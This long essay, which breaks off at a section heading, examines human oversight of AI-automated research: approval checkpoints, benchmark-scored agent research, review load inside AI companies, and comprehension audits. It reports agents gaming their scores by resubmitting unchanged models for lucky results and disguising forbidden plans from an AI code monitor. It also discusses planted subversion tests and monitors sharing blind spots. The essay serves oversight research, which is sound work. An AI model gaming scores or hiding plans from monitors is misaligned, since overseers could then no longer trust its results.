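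Putting the barrier between design and production makes some sense, because a design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. Making it takes materials, equipment and time, which give other people a chance to intervene. But a dangerous design is also information, and like the 2011 manuscripts, it may be hard to contain once several people have it. Automated research on software has no comparable barrier, because the same AI system can write a program and run it within minutes, without ordering supplies or booking a laboratory.

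## Autonomous research agents: human approval from topic to publication

People can stop automated research on software between the idea and the result only if the system that does the work has stopping points built in. In one project from August 2026, a person approves each stage. In another from the same month, people set the problem and the scoring at the start, then left AI agents (models that plan and carry out many steps by themselves) to work for up to two days.

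### Five approvals and a record of each

*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first project, a system called BLAZE. Its agents read the literature, argue over hypotheses, run experiments on computers and draft papers. A person must approve the work at five checkpoints. The table groups the last two because both come shortly before outsiders see the result.

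| Checkpoint | What the person examines | What a refusal would still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Topic selection | Scientific relevance, feasibility and scope | The whole project |
| Idea formation | Novelty, evidence and expected contribution | Experiments on a weak or unsuitable hypothesis |
| Experimentation | Computing cost, sensitive data and use of resources | The experiment itself |
| Submission; ethics and authorship | Claims, evidence, reproducibility, presentation, attribution and responsible disclosure | Publication, but not the experiment |

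Three of the five approvals come before the experiment, where the 2011 bird flu reviews had a gap. But the experiment approval mostly concerns cost and data. An "Ethics Agent" checks earlier whether a result might be dangerous, by scoring the risks of each hypothesis, and can send the hypothesis to a human.

Agents may start an experiment only from an approved plan, which fixes the hypothesis, the data, the comparison, the measure of success, the budget and the conditions for stopping. An agent may repair a program that crashes, but changing the data or the measure, or departing from the plan in any other way, needs human approval. Like rules of engagement, these limits bind the agents without a new meeting for every run. They also address the risk that, after early approval, a system may later choose experiments nobody considered. That protection depends on the software detecting when it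 has left the plan.

For each decision, BLAZE stores the name of the person responsible, the time, the reason, the scope of the approval, the version of the project and an artifact hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Almost any change to the file produces a different code, so an auditor could establish which version somebody approved. Such a record would have helped after the Minab strike, where it is still unclear which images the reviewers looked at.

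The record is weaker evidence of what the person understood. An approver could read a summary by one of the agents, paste a sentence from it into the reason field, and leave a complete entry. A comprehension audit, which tests what the approver understood, would be better evidence.

### No test of the approvals yet

Yao and colleagues report three completed analyses: an open-ended research project, an attempt to improve results on a fixed set of benchmarks (standard tests), and a comparison of the files that four research systems left behind. These show that BLAZE can keep its code, logs, failed attempts and claims linked. Nobody gave the approvers faulty work and counted how much of it they stopped, so the analyses do not show whether the approvals catch errors. Yao and colleagues state that the analyses do not establish a general improvement in scientific reliability.

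In one case, a check did change the output. BLAZE had tested a method for telling good runs of an ice-shelf model from bad ones, and a draft sentence claimed "superior performance" for the method. An automatic check compared that sentence with the stored evidence, which came from 36 runs at a single setting, and several further tests were still to be done. The final sentence claims success only at that setting. The correction was useful, but software made it, so it is not evidence about the human checkpoints.

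A planned study comes closer. Fifty students would review manuscripts, and half would receive AI feedback before revising their reviews. Experts would first list the major problems in each manuscript, so the researchers would know how many there were to find. Hamre's defence of NATO's record in 1999 lacked that number. Recruitment had not begun when the paper came out, and the study tests whether AI feedback helps reviewers, not how well BLAZE's five approvals work. But the same design would suit those approvals well. Researchers could prepare projects with known flaws, mix them with sound ones and see which the approvers let through.

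The criticism that informs a human's decision may also not be independent. Before a person decides, agents in roles such as sceptic, methodologist and reviewer criticise the idea. Yao and colleagues warn that in other systems such agents often run on the same model and use the same sources, which can produce a false consensus. BLAZE's agents all consult one knowledge base, so a wrong entry could mislead every agent and then the human who reads their conclusions.

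The approvals also take time. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied papers from FARS, a different automated system, which wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. If each had needed five approvals, someone would have had to make a decision every 30 minutes, day and night. One person working eight hours every day would have had about ten minutes for each decision. The real load would be heavier, because many ideas that need a decision never become papers.

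Pal and Mueller built a visual tool that maps papers by subject, novelty, review score and recurring weaknesses to help people choose what to read. They state that it does not replace expert review. Its scores come from an automated reviewer, which gave about three quarters of the 103 papers they analysed between 5 and 6 points, so the scores alone do little to separate them. If the automated reviewer missed a paper's flaw, that paper could easily end up low on a human's reading list. A laboratory with few approvers might do better to have them examine two decisions properly than sign off on five with less scrutiny.

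### What people fixed before the agents started

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took people out of the middle of the process. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten alignment failures out of small, openly available models. An alignment failure is behavior contrary to what a model's developers want. The ten included deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

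For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that the paper described the code correctly. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score from a separate evaluator. The five agents could see and build on one another's results.

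No person had to approve the individual methods. The human decisions came earlier:

- which failure to work on, and in which model;
- which three to five benchmarks would make up the score, and which further benchmark would stay hidden from the agents;
- how to combine the results into one number;
- how much general ability the model had to keep;
- which shortcuts to forbid, such as training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model;
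- how much time and computing power each attempt could use.

The way of combining results is a good example of control through a formula. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, multiplying them together and taking the corresponding root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore cannot get a good score by ignoring the hardest benchmark, and nobody has to read its method to enforce this.

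Before accepting each benchmark, people inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses. That would expose a badly broken benchmark, but it could miss a less common fault. If 5 percent of the answers in a benchmark were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong answers about 28 percent of the time.

### The agents' results, and how much the human ideas mattered

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Every top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents situations that might provoke the bad behaviour and scores the conversation that follows. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.

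They also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 that the evaluator had scored, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a central mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The result shows that agents can search through methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour against the $150 paid to the researchers, but not that they would beat people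 who could also keep experimenting.

In another comparison, more directly relevant to control, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Human guidance about the method made no detectable difference to the score.

The choice of benchmarks did make a difference. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests. So in this experiment people influenced the outcome mostly by choosing the problem and the measure. (They had influenced the methods too, less directly, since all the agents had read the human literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods followed one approach, which built on a paper from 2023.)

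Scoping was the form of control here, and it worked for 1,601 methods without anyone approving each one. To approve each method, a person would have had to predict from a description whether it would work. This seems hard, because on three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

### What got past the score

A monitor reviewed the agents' work after each run and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. Some cases involved more than one kind:

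- In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent's reasoning called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI monitor that approved the code.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

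The rules evidently helped, but 2.4 percent is only the rate of detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so the monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the evaluation itself.

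A less dramatic problem came from the measures people had chosen. Three tests were supposed to ensure that the training did not damage the model's general abilities. The evaluator rejected a method only if its score was below the original model's by more than statistical error could explain. Each test had a few hundred questions, so a method could pass even if the score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points.

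The ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. Each fall was within the permitted margin, but together they are very unlikely to be chance. If each result had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The check was applied to each method separately, so it could not detect this pattern. Chen and colleagues disclose this and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

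This could happen without any agent cheating, because the agents improved what people had asked them to improve, within limits that people had set too loosely. A larger test or a stricter limit would fix the problem, and either would apply automatically to every later method. But someone has to notice the problem first, and abilities outside the three tests could have declined without anybody knowing.

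Chen and colleagues set tighter limits when they tried the approach on a much more capable model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but could not invent new training methods. People also ruled out any solution that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, or to refuse harmless requests. In about 60 hours the agent got the model to an alignment score of 65 percent, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Each extra rule blocked a way to raise the score without fixing the behaviour, but somebody had to think of each rule in advance.

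### Proposals that nobody can score

Much research has no benchmark score to improve, so someone has to judge whether a question is important, whether an experiment would answer it and whether the conclusion follows. BLAZE asks people to make this kind of judgement when they approve a topic or an idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models can make such judgements, and its data also show a good deal about how humans make them.

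Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart.

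The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs of proposals, each model's result has a margin of about ten points either way. Fable 5 could therefore barely be distinguished from guessing, and almost none of the other models could be. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

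Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agent ability. The lowest score, about 41 percent, is still consistent with guessing in a test this small.

The 60 percent may not be a fixed limit. Fable 5 got 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse on the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. They think future models could catch up with the researchers.

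The human figure of 77 percent comes from combining scores by different people. A more usual calculation gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures are for pairs selected for a clear preference. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

The schedule also gave them only about six minutes to assess each proposal alone and four more to discuss it. On the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More time would probably help with some of the disagreements, since 17 percent arose because someone had misread the proposal. But careful people can still disagree about what will work, which accounted for another 23 percent, and about how much weight to give importance, novelty and practicality,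 which accounted for 21 percent.

In a system like BLAZE, if one approver's choice between two reasonable ideas hardly predicts another's, the decision depends a lot on who is on duty. Approvers may still agree about terrible ideas. These proposals had already passed several rounds of automatic selection, so few were likely to be terrible, and agreement might be higher on a less filtered set.

Good writing makes a proposal harder to judge, because an approver who reads quickly will mostly see the presentation. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals that six AI models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with papers published in the same fields in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which found that the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

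Agreement with experts also doesn't prove that a proposal is good. TASTE contains no results from carrying out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally be right. A laboratory could check by running a random selection of the proposed studies, including some that the experts rejected, but each study would take months of work.

### Why a measure extends control

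When people choose a good measure, they make a difficult judgement once and a computer applies it to every result. Chen and colleagues could spend their time on a few dozen benchmarks, and 1,601 methods then had to meet the same standard. If they doubted a score, they could use more computing power to make it more accurate, by running the training again or adding more test questions.

If people approve only the research topic, someone still has to judge every result. Approving the topic "how might a model hide its intentions?" rules out research on other subjects, but not mistaken studies of that one. Reviewers have to tell the sound studies from the mistaken ones, and their work grows with the number of studies. Conference reviewers already face this problem as submissions increase.

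Small differences in a judge's accuracy also add up when there are many candidates. Suppose a laboratory compares 64 proposals two at a time in a knockout, so the best one must win six comparisons. If the judge is right 77 percent of the time, the best proposal wins with probability 0.77⁶, or about 21 percent. At 60 percent accuracy this falls to about 5 percent, and a coin toss would give 1.6 percent. The calculation treats the experts' preferences as correct and every comparison as equally easy. Both assumptions are generous, because TASTE used the clearer pairs.

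Errors are also harder to discover. Repeating a test usually exposes a lucky score, but a persuasive, mistaken argument may convince the next reader for the same reason it convinced the first. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research done by AI could fail in this way even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Many important tasks have no clear standard of success, and humans and agents may overlook the same systematic errors. Developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it was not. As in Belgrade, the checks would share an error, but there would be no embassy staff to reveal it the next morning.

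The contrast is one of degree, because a measured result still needs someone to judge whether the benchmark represents the real problem, and a wrong benchmark can mislead every agent at once. People can also turn part of a vague question into something measurable. BLAZE requires hypotheses that evidence could contradict and plans that specify the comparison and the measure before an experiment begins. A reviewer can then at least check whether the agents followed their plan, even if the importance of the result remains a matter of opinion.

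Relying on measures has its own drawback, because it affects which research gets done. Yao and colleagues warn that automated selection may favour problems that are cheap and easy to measure over uncertain or long-term ones. If a company let agents work only where it could score them, it would control that work fairly well, but failures without a benchmark would have to wait for human researchers. Chen and colleagues give new and rare failures as the main examples. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI systems will develop, so that people can build the tests in advance.

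## AI-written research inside AI companies: who still reads the work

AI writes at least three quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company statements cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026). Some of that code prepares training data, runs experiments or calculates their results, so a mistake in it can affect the next model. When no benchmark can show whether the work is right, the main check is the person who approves it. That person can usually refuse, but whether they have the information and time to know when to refuse depends on how much of the work they read.

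### How much of the work Claude does

In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from a filing for the company's planned stock market listing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, not 45 times as fast. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check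 much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

One reason code can grow so much faster than progress came up in the online discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and their other work limits how much code is useful, then even instant coding could only double their output. A 45-fold increase therefore suggests that the other work has changed too, or that much of the new code is of a kind nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as extra tests and throwaway tools. Such code may need less careful reading, but someone has to identify it.

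Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The term comes from a scale by the research institute Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". More than 90 percent of the work was at the next level down, "collaborates", or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

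As Bodkin and colleagues point out, this definition requires a human to approve the work but not to understand it. A researcher who reads every line and one who glances at a summary both count as supervising. The 26 percent figure therefore measures who does the work and provides very little information about how well anyone checks it.

Claude also did most of the measuring. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. If Claude tends to misjudge its own contribution, the second model may well repeat the mistake. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Public evidence on the automation of AI research still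 depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

### What people still look at

According to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at the same time in August. Nobody could watch them all, so software does most of the monitoring. One system checks actions before agents carry them out. It blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed for that month, or about one in 47,000. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000.

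Staff read more than those 50, since they also routinely approve code and results. The first system looks for dangerous actions, so an agent that uses the wrong comparison in an experiment by mistake would probably not set it off. Most mistakes of that kind are left for whoever approves the result to catch.

Some researchers say they no longer read much of the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who barely looks at raw code any more, and a pseudonymous colleague who says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only a few people, and those who worry about the change may be more likely to speak about it. But Boris Cherny, the creator and head of Claude Code, a widely used programming tool, gives a similar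 picture of normal practice. He wrote in July that Anthropic was at the third step of a scale of AI adoption, where automatic reviews check the work and people intervene only for exceptions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote its prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A backlog of work awaiting review would at least be a sign that the review was real. If output keeps multiplying and no backlog forms, reviewers have become much faster, software has taken over their job, or they are reading less.

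### The same hours spread over more work

Suppose 20 people in a research group each spend six hours a day reviewing, for a total of 120 hours. If they have 100 items to review each day, each gets 72 minutes. If agents raise the number to 1,000 and the group hires nobody, each gets 7.2 minutes. The log looks equally good in both cases because it lists every item as reviewed.

Seven minutes may be enough to review a corrected typing error, but not to work out whether a new way of filtering training data has removed something important. The group could instead keep spending 72 minutes on each item it reviews and leave 900 items unread, which would at least make the shortage of review time visible. Or it could spend 72 minutes on each of the 50 riskiest items and divide the remaining 60 hours among the other 950, at just under four minutes each. That is probably the best of the three options,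 provided someone can identify the 50 riskiest items without reading all 1,000.

Anthropic's ratio is more extreme than the one in this example. An engineer who spent half an hour a day in 2024 reading everything an average colleague wrote would now need more than 22 hours a day at the same speed, so presumably nobody tries to read it all.

A company could estimate how much time its reviewers spend on each item they approve. Chan and colleagues propose, among other measurements, software that records how researchers divide their day, including time spent reviewing AI output. The company could divide that review time by the number of approved items. The resulting average would not show how hard anyone was thinking, and staff might dislike being tracked, but it would be more informative than a count of approvals.

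### Demand, capacity and the oversight gap

In the example, the need for review rises tenfold while the hours available for it stay the same. Chan and colleagues call the need *oversight demand* and the ability to meet it *oversight capacity*, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap depends on the demand and on how much of the capacity people use.

Automation affects all of these, and in both directions:

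| | How automation could narrow the gap | How automation could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | More capable systems may make fewer mistakes than people | Agents produce more work, may exploit a flawed measure or learn from tampered data, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision |
| Capacity | Researchers have more free time, agents leave detailed logs, and AI tools may review work better or more cheaply than people | Companies may keep fewer researchers, who lose touch with the code, and results may use mathematics that reviewers do not know |
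| Oversight carried out | Software can monitor agents continuously | Staff may hand over a task without supervising it, or rush because everything moves faster |

Researchers may spend the hours that automation frees on starting more experiments rather than on review, which increases the demand for review again. But if agents become reliable enough that most items need little attention, a tenfold increase in output need not increase that demand tenfold. To tell whether the gap between the review needed and the review done is growing, a company has to know how many mistakes there are and how many its reviewers catch, not just the volume of code.

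### Two ways to measure what review misses

Chan and colleagues suggest two measurements that come close to this. The first is an experiment in which a company instructs an AI system to subvert the research in a sealed-off copy of the company's working environment. The company records what percentage of the attempts its oversight detects, overall and for each type of task. It knows the total number of attempts because it arranged them.

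A high detection rate would be good evidence that the company can catch the kinds of deliberate subversion it thought to test. It would not show how often AI systems attempt subversion unprompted, and the systems and reviewers may behave differently in an artificial environment. Bodkin and colleagues also object that the proposal emphasises automated monitors rather than whether the humans understand what they are approving. A company could partly address this objection by also planting ordinary mistakes and sending some to its human reviewers on a normal working day.

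For the second measurement, the company takes a random sample of real AI-generated code, analyses and logs from past work. For each item, it records whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects turned up later, including how serious they were and how long they took to find. If many serious defects turn up after approval, the reviews are missing them.

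This approach uses real mistakes from real projects, but it counts only those that somebody eventually finds. Chan and colleagues warn that existing methods may be better at catching human errors than AI ones. Suppose people leave defects in 10 of every 100 pieces of work and AI leaves them in 16. If later testing exposes 80 percent of the human defects and 50 percent of the AI defects, the company will find eight of each and conclude that people and AI are equally reliable.

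Comparing reviewed work with unreviewed work is also difficult. Staff probably choose the riskiest items for careful review, so those items may have more defects than the rest even if the review was excellent. Assigning some items to careful review at random would give a fairer comparison. The company would also have to distinguish a quick glance from a detailed audit, since both can be logged as human review.

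Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of both measurements as low to moderate. They consider the retrospective study the most laborious of their proposals for tracking oversight, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. By the time the study reveals a clear pattern, the faulty work may already have shaped a model. Neither measurement comes with a threshold at which the company has to stop.

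### Review comments in open-source projects

Companies have published little about how their staff review AI-written code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public collections of code on the website GitHub, from 224 organisations that develop AI. Programmers submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can examine and comment on before someone merges it into the project. The study compares the period from October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before programmers commonly used AI agents. To treat all periods alike, it counts only reviews, comments and merges within eight weeks of submission.

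By the second quarter of 2026, about 17 percent of pull requests had a trace left by an AI coding tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. The true share of AI-written changes must be higher, because some tools leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter had nearly tripled since early 2024.

The first two rows of the table give their results. The last two follow from their monthly totals.

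| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, AI traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that another person reviewed | about 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, in reviewed pull requests | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

People still formally review most changes, but they write less than half as many comments per line as they used to. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. The pattern resembles the invented example, in which every item is still reviewed but the time for each one shrinks.

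The lower rows show that comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, and that by June reviewers commented as often on changes with traces of AI as on the others. Comments per line fell more because changes got longer than because reviewers commented less. This is less worrying if the additional lines are in automatically generated files, which the count includes and nobody needs to read closely. But if they are new logic, one comment on 772 lines probably reflects a less thorough reading than one comment on 366.

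A comment is also only a rough sign of attention. A reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to say, especially if the code has improved or an automatic reviewer has already dealt with the small errors. The study leaves out the summaries that reviewers write at the end. The 8-point gap in review rates between the two kinds of change disappears when Bodkin and colleagues give more weight to projects with more core contributors, so a few busy projects may account for it. Because some AI use leaves no trace, the middle column also contains AI-written code.

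The least-reviewed changes came from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, mostly with automation tools. People reviewed roughly half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only about 20 percent by June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5 percent to 15 percent. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44 percent of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so much of the fall comes from projects that joined the sample later. The study selected the accounts by volume and did not establish how many used AI.

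None of this is direct evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, whose private code may get more or less scrutiny. But the data show that the amount of discussion each line of code receives can change greatly while the review rate stays steady. A company that publishes only the percentage of its code that somebody has reviewed would not reveal that change.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, instead of counting their comments. In a comprehension audit, those people explain the research to independent experts, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they can't explain it, the work stops until they can.

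The auditors choose what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, a unit of work with a purpose and someone accountable for it. It might be a completed experiment with its conclusions, or a change to how a model is trained, and it may have taken hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the agents and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. The auditors can pick contributions because they are important or new, or because there are signs of hurried review, such as a team suddenly producing three times as much code with fewer comments. They should also choose some at random, to follow trends and so that no team can be sure of being left out of the audits.

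They then prepare without telling the team. They read the designs, code, results and records of decisions, and may use AI to help them as long as they end up understanding the material themselves. If the evidence of human understanding is already good, or the risk is low, they can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why, unless they selected the audit at random.

The team gets only short notice of the meeting, to prevent cramming. For up to 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and what changed along the way. Team members may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse anything or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned after approving the work, because the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it.

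The standard for understanding the work varies with the subject. Somebody on the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process that led to it, while good familiarity is enough for the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, something the whole field often cannot do. No individual needs to know everything, as long as at least one person can answer questions about each important aspect.

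There are three grades:

- *Pass*: the team shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined, though they may recommend improvements.
- *Conditional pass*: there is a gap in a less critical part, or an expert has left, and a manager has to fix the problem by a deadline.
- *Failure*: the team does not understand something important, so it must pause further development of the contribution, and the company must pause any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use.

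If the meeting does not take place in time, the work goes on hold as though the team had failed. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, a department loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Individuals should face no punishment. The auditors lift the restrictions only after checking that the team has filled the gap.

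A fictional case in the paper shows what this adds to ordinary review. A team of five has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 percent of it, and people reviewed every pull request. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes any run that stops early. But when an auditor asks to see where, the program turns out to fill in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win without completing the tests. Nobody on the team knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

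### What the audits cost and what they could miss

No company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a first pilot of 22 audits over three months. Excluding the auditors' introductory training, the pilot would take two external auditors about 1,000 hours in total, or 45 per audit, and the staff whose work they examine about 150 hours, or seven per audit. A large AI company could pay for this more easily than it could find auditors who know the field well enough and do not already work for a competitor.

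The number 22 comes from a simple calculation. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 10 percent, 22 audits give about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 25 percent, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance, and with a rate of 5 percent, it takes 45 audits to reach 90 percent. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure they come across. If they recognised only half, they would detect failures in 5 percent of audits when the true rate was 10 percent, and they would need about twice as many audits.

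Audits that are likely to find one failure can also miss most of the others. If a company made 1,000 contributions in those three months and its staff did not understand 100 of them, 22 random audits would catch about two. The random checks in the American policy on dangerous biology have the same limitation. An audit programme would stop very few individual mistakes, but it can show a company that its researchers are losing their understanding of the work, and it may lead them to read more carefully because their own work could be audited next.

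Another fictional case shows that a team can pass with a wrong result. An engineer sees a benchmark score jump by six points, runs the test again, gets a normal score and reports that one. The engineer admits not knowing the cause and, when pressed, cannot justify leaving out the first run. The team still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer understands what happened. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately base the verdict on understanding alone, so that people have no reason to hide their doubts and a failure always means a lack of understanding. Somebody else therefore has to check whether the science is sound.

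The auditors' independence is also a weak point. They may rely on the company for fees or access, and only a few companies could hire them. A company in a close race will be tempted to weaken the standard when a failed audit would delay a release. Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like governments to require the audits and stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Their pilot would be voluntary and would not block anything. It could show how long the audits take and whether two auditors give the same grade. But if the auditors found no problems, nobody would know whether the staff understood everything or the questions were too easy.

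### Whether tests and automatic review can replace reading

Some researchers think humans don't need to read the work at all. Bodkin and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, whose research agenda is to fully automate AI research without human inspection, and Recursive, a startup that relies on automatic reviewers to catch agents that cheat on their measures. Both groups acknowledge that safety is an open problem.

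This view has a good precedent. Programmers once wrote instructions close to the ones a processor carries out. Today they write in languages such as Python and let other software translate, and hardly anyone reads the translation. Chan and colleagues use the comparison to suggest that automation can let people control more complicated systems, although they note that translation programs occasionally introduce subtle errors. Software can also run the same tests on the thousandth item as carefully as on the first, which a person with 7.2 minutes cannot do. It is fairer to compare automatic review with that hurried person than with an ideal reader who has ample time.

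The comparison with translation does not hold where there is no exact statement of what the program should do. A translator has a fixed task, and its users can test it against precise rules. An agent asked to "find out whether this data improves the model" has to choose the data, the comparison and the measure, and it may address the wrong question with code that runs without errors. In the fictional audit, the program that filled in missing scores did not crash and had passed its routine tests. A test for that fault would have been easy to write, but only someone who had thought of the fault could have written it.

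An AI reviewer could read all 1,000 items and check the assumptions in each, so it might catch a faulty one. But if it ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, both could make the same error.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that automatic review cannot replace human understanding until it has been proved adequate. They don't apply the same standard to human review, which nobody has proved adequate either and which their own data suggest is becoming less thorough. Their stronger argument is that people have to build the automatic reviewers and decide what to test. If nobody understands the reviewers and the tests, their failures will go unnoticed.

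They also go too far in calling approval without comprehension meaningless. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot bombs a target that he or she cannot see and has not investigated, which can be reasonable if others have investigated it properly. A researcher who approves unread code is in a similar position when reliable tests cover the ways it could go wrong, as may often be the case for routine code. But the researcher who approves a new experiment may be the only person with any reason to ask whether it measures the right thing, and no earlier stage will have checked this for them.

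## Training and release decisions: what companies and outside evaluators can stop

Researchers approve experiments one at a time, but a few times a year AI companies also decide whether to train a new model and what to do with it afterwards. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back at one of these points, so a check changed what happened, unlike in Belgrade and Minab. Outside evaluators were gaining access to the companies' work, but the companies made these decisions themselves.

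### The model OpenAI did not release

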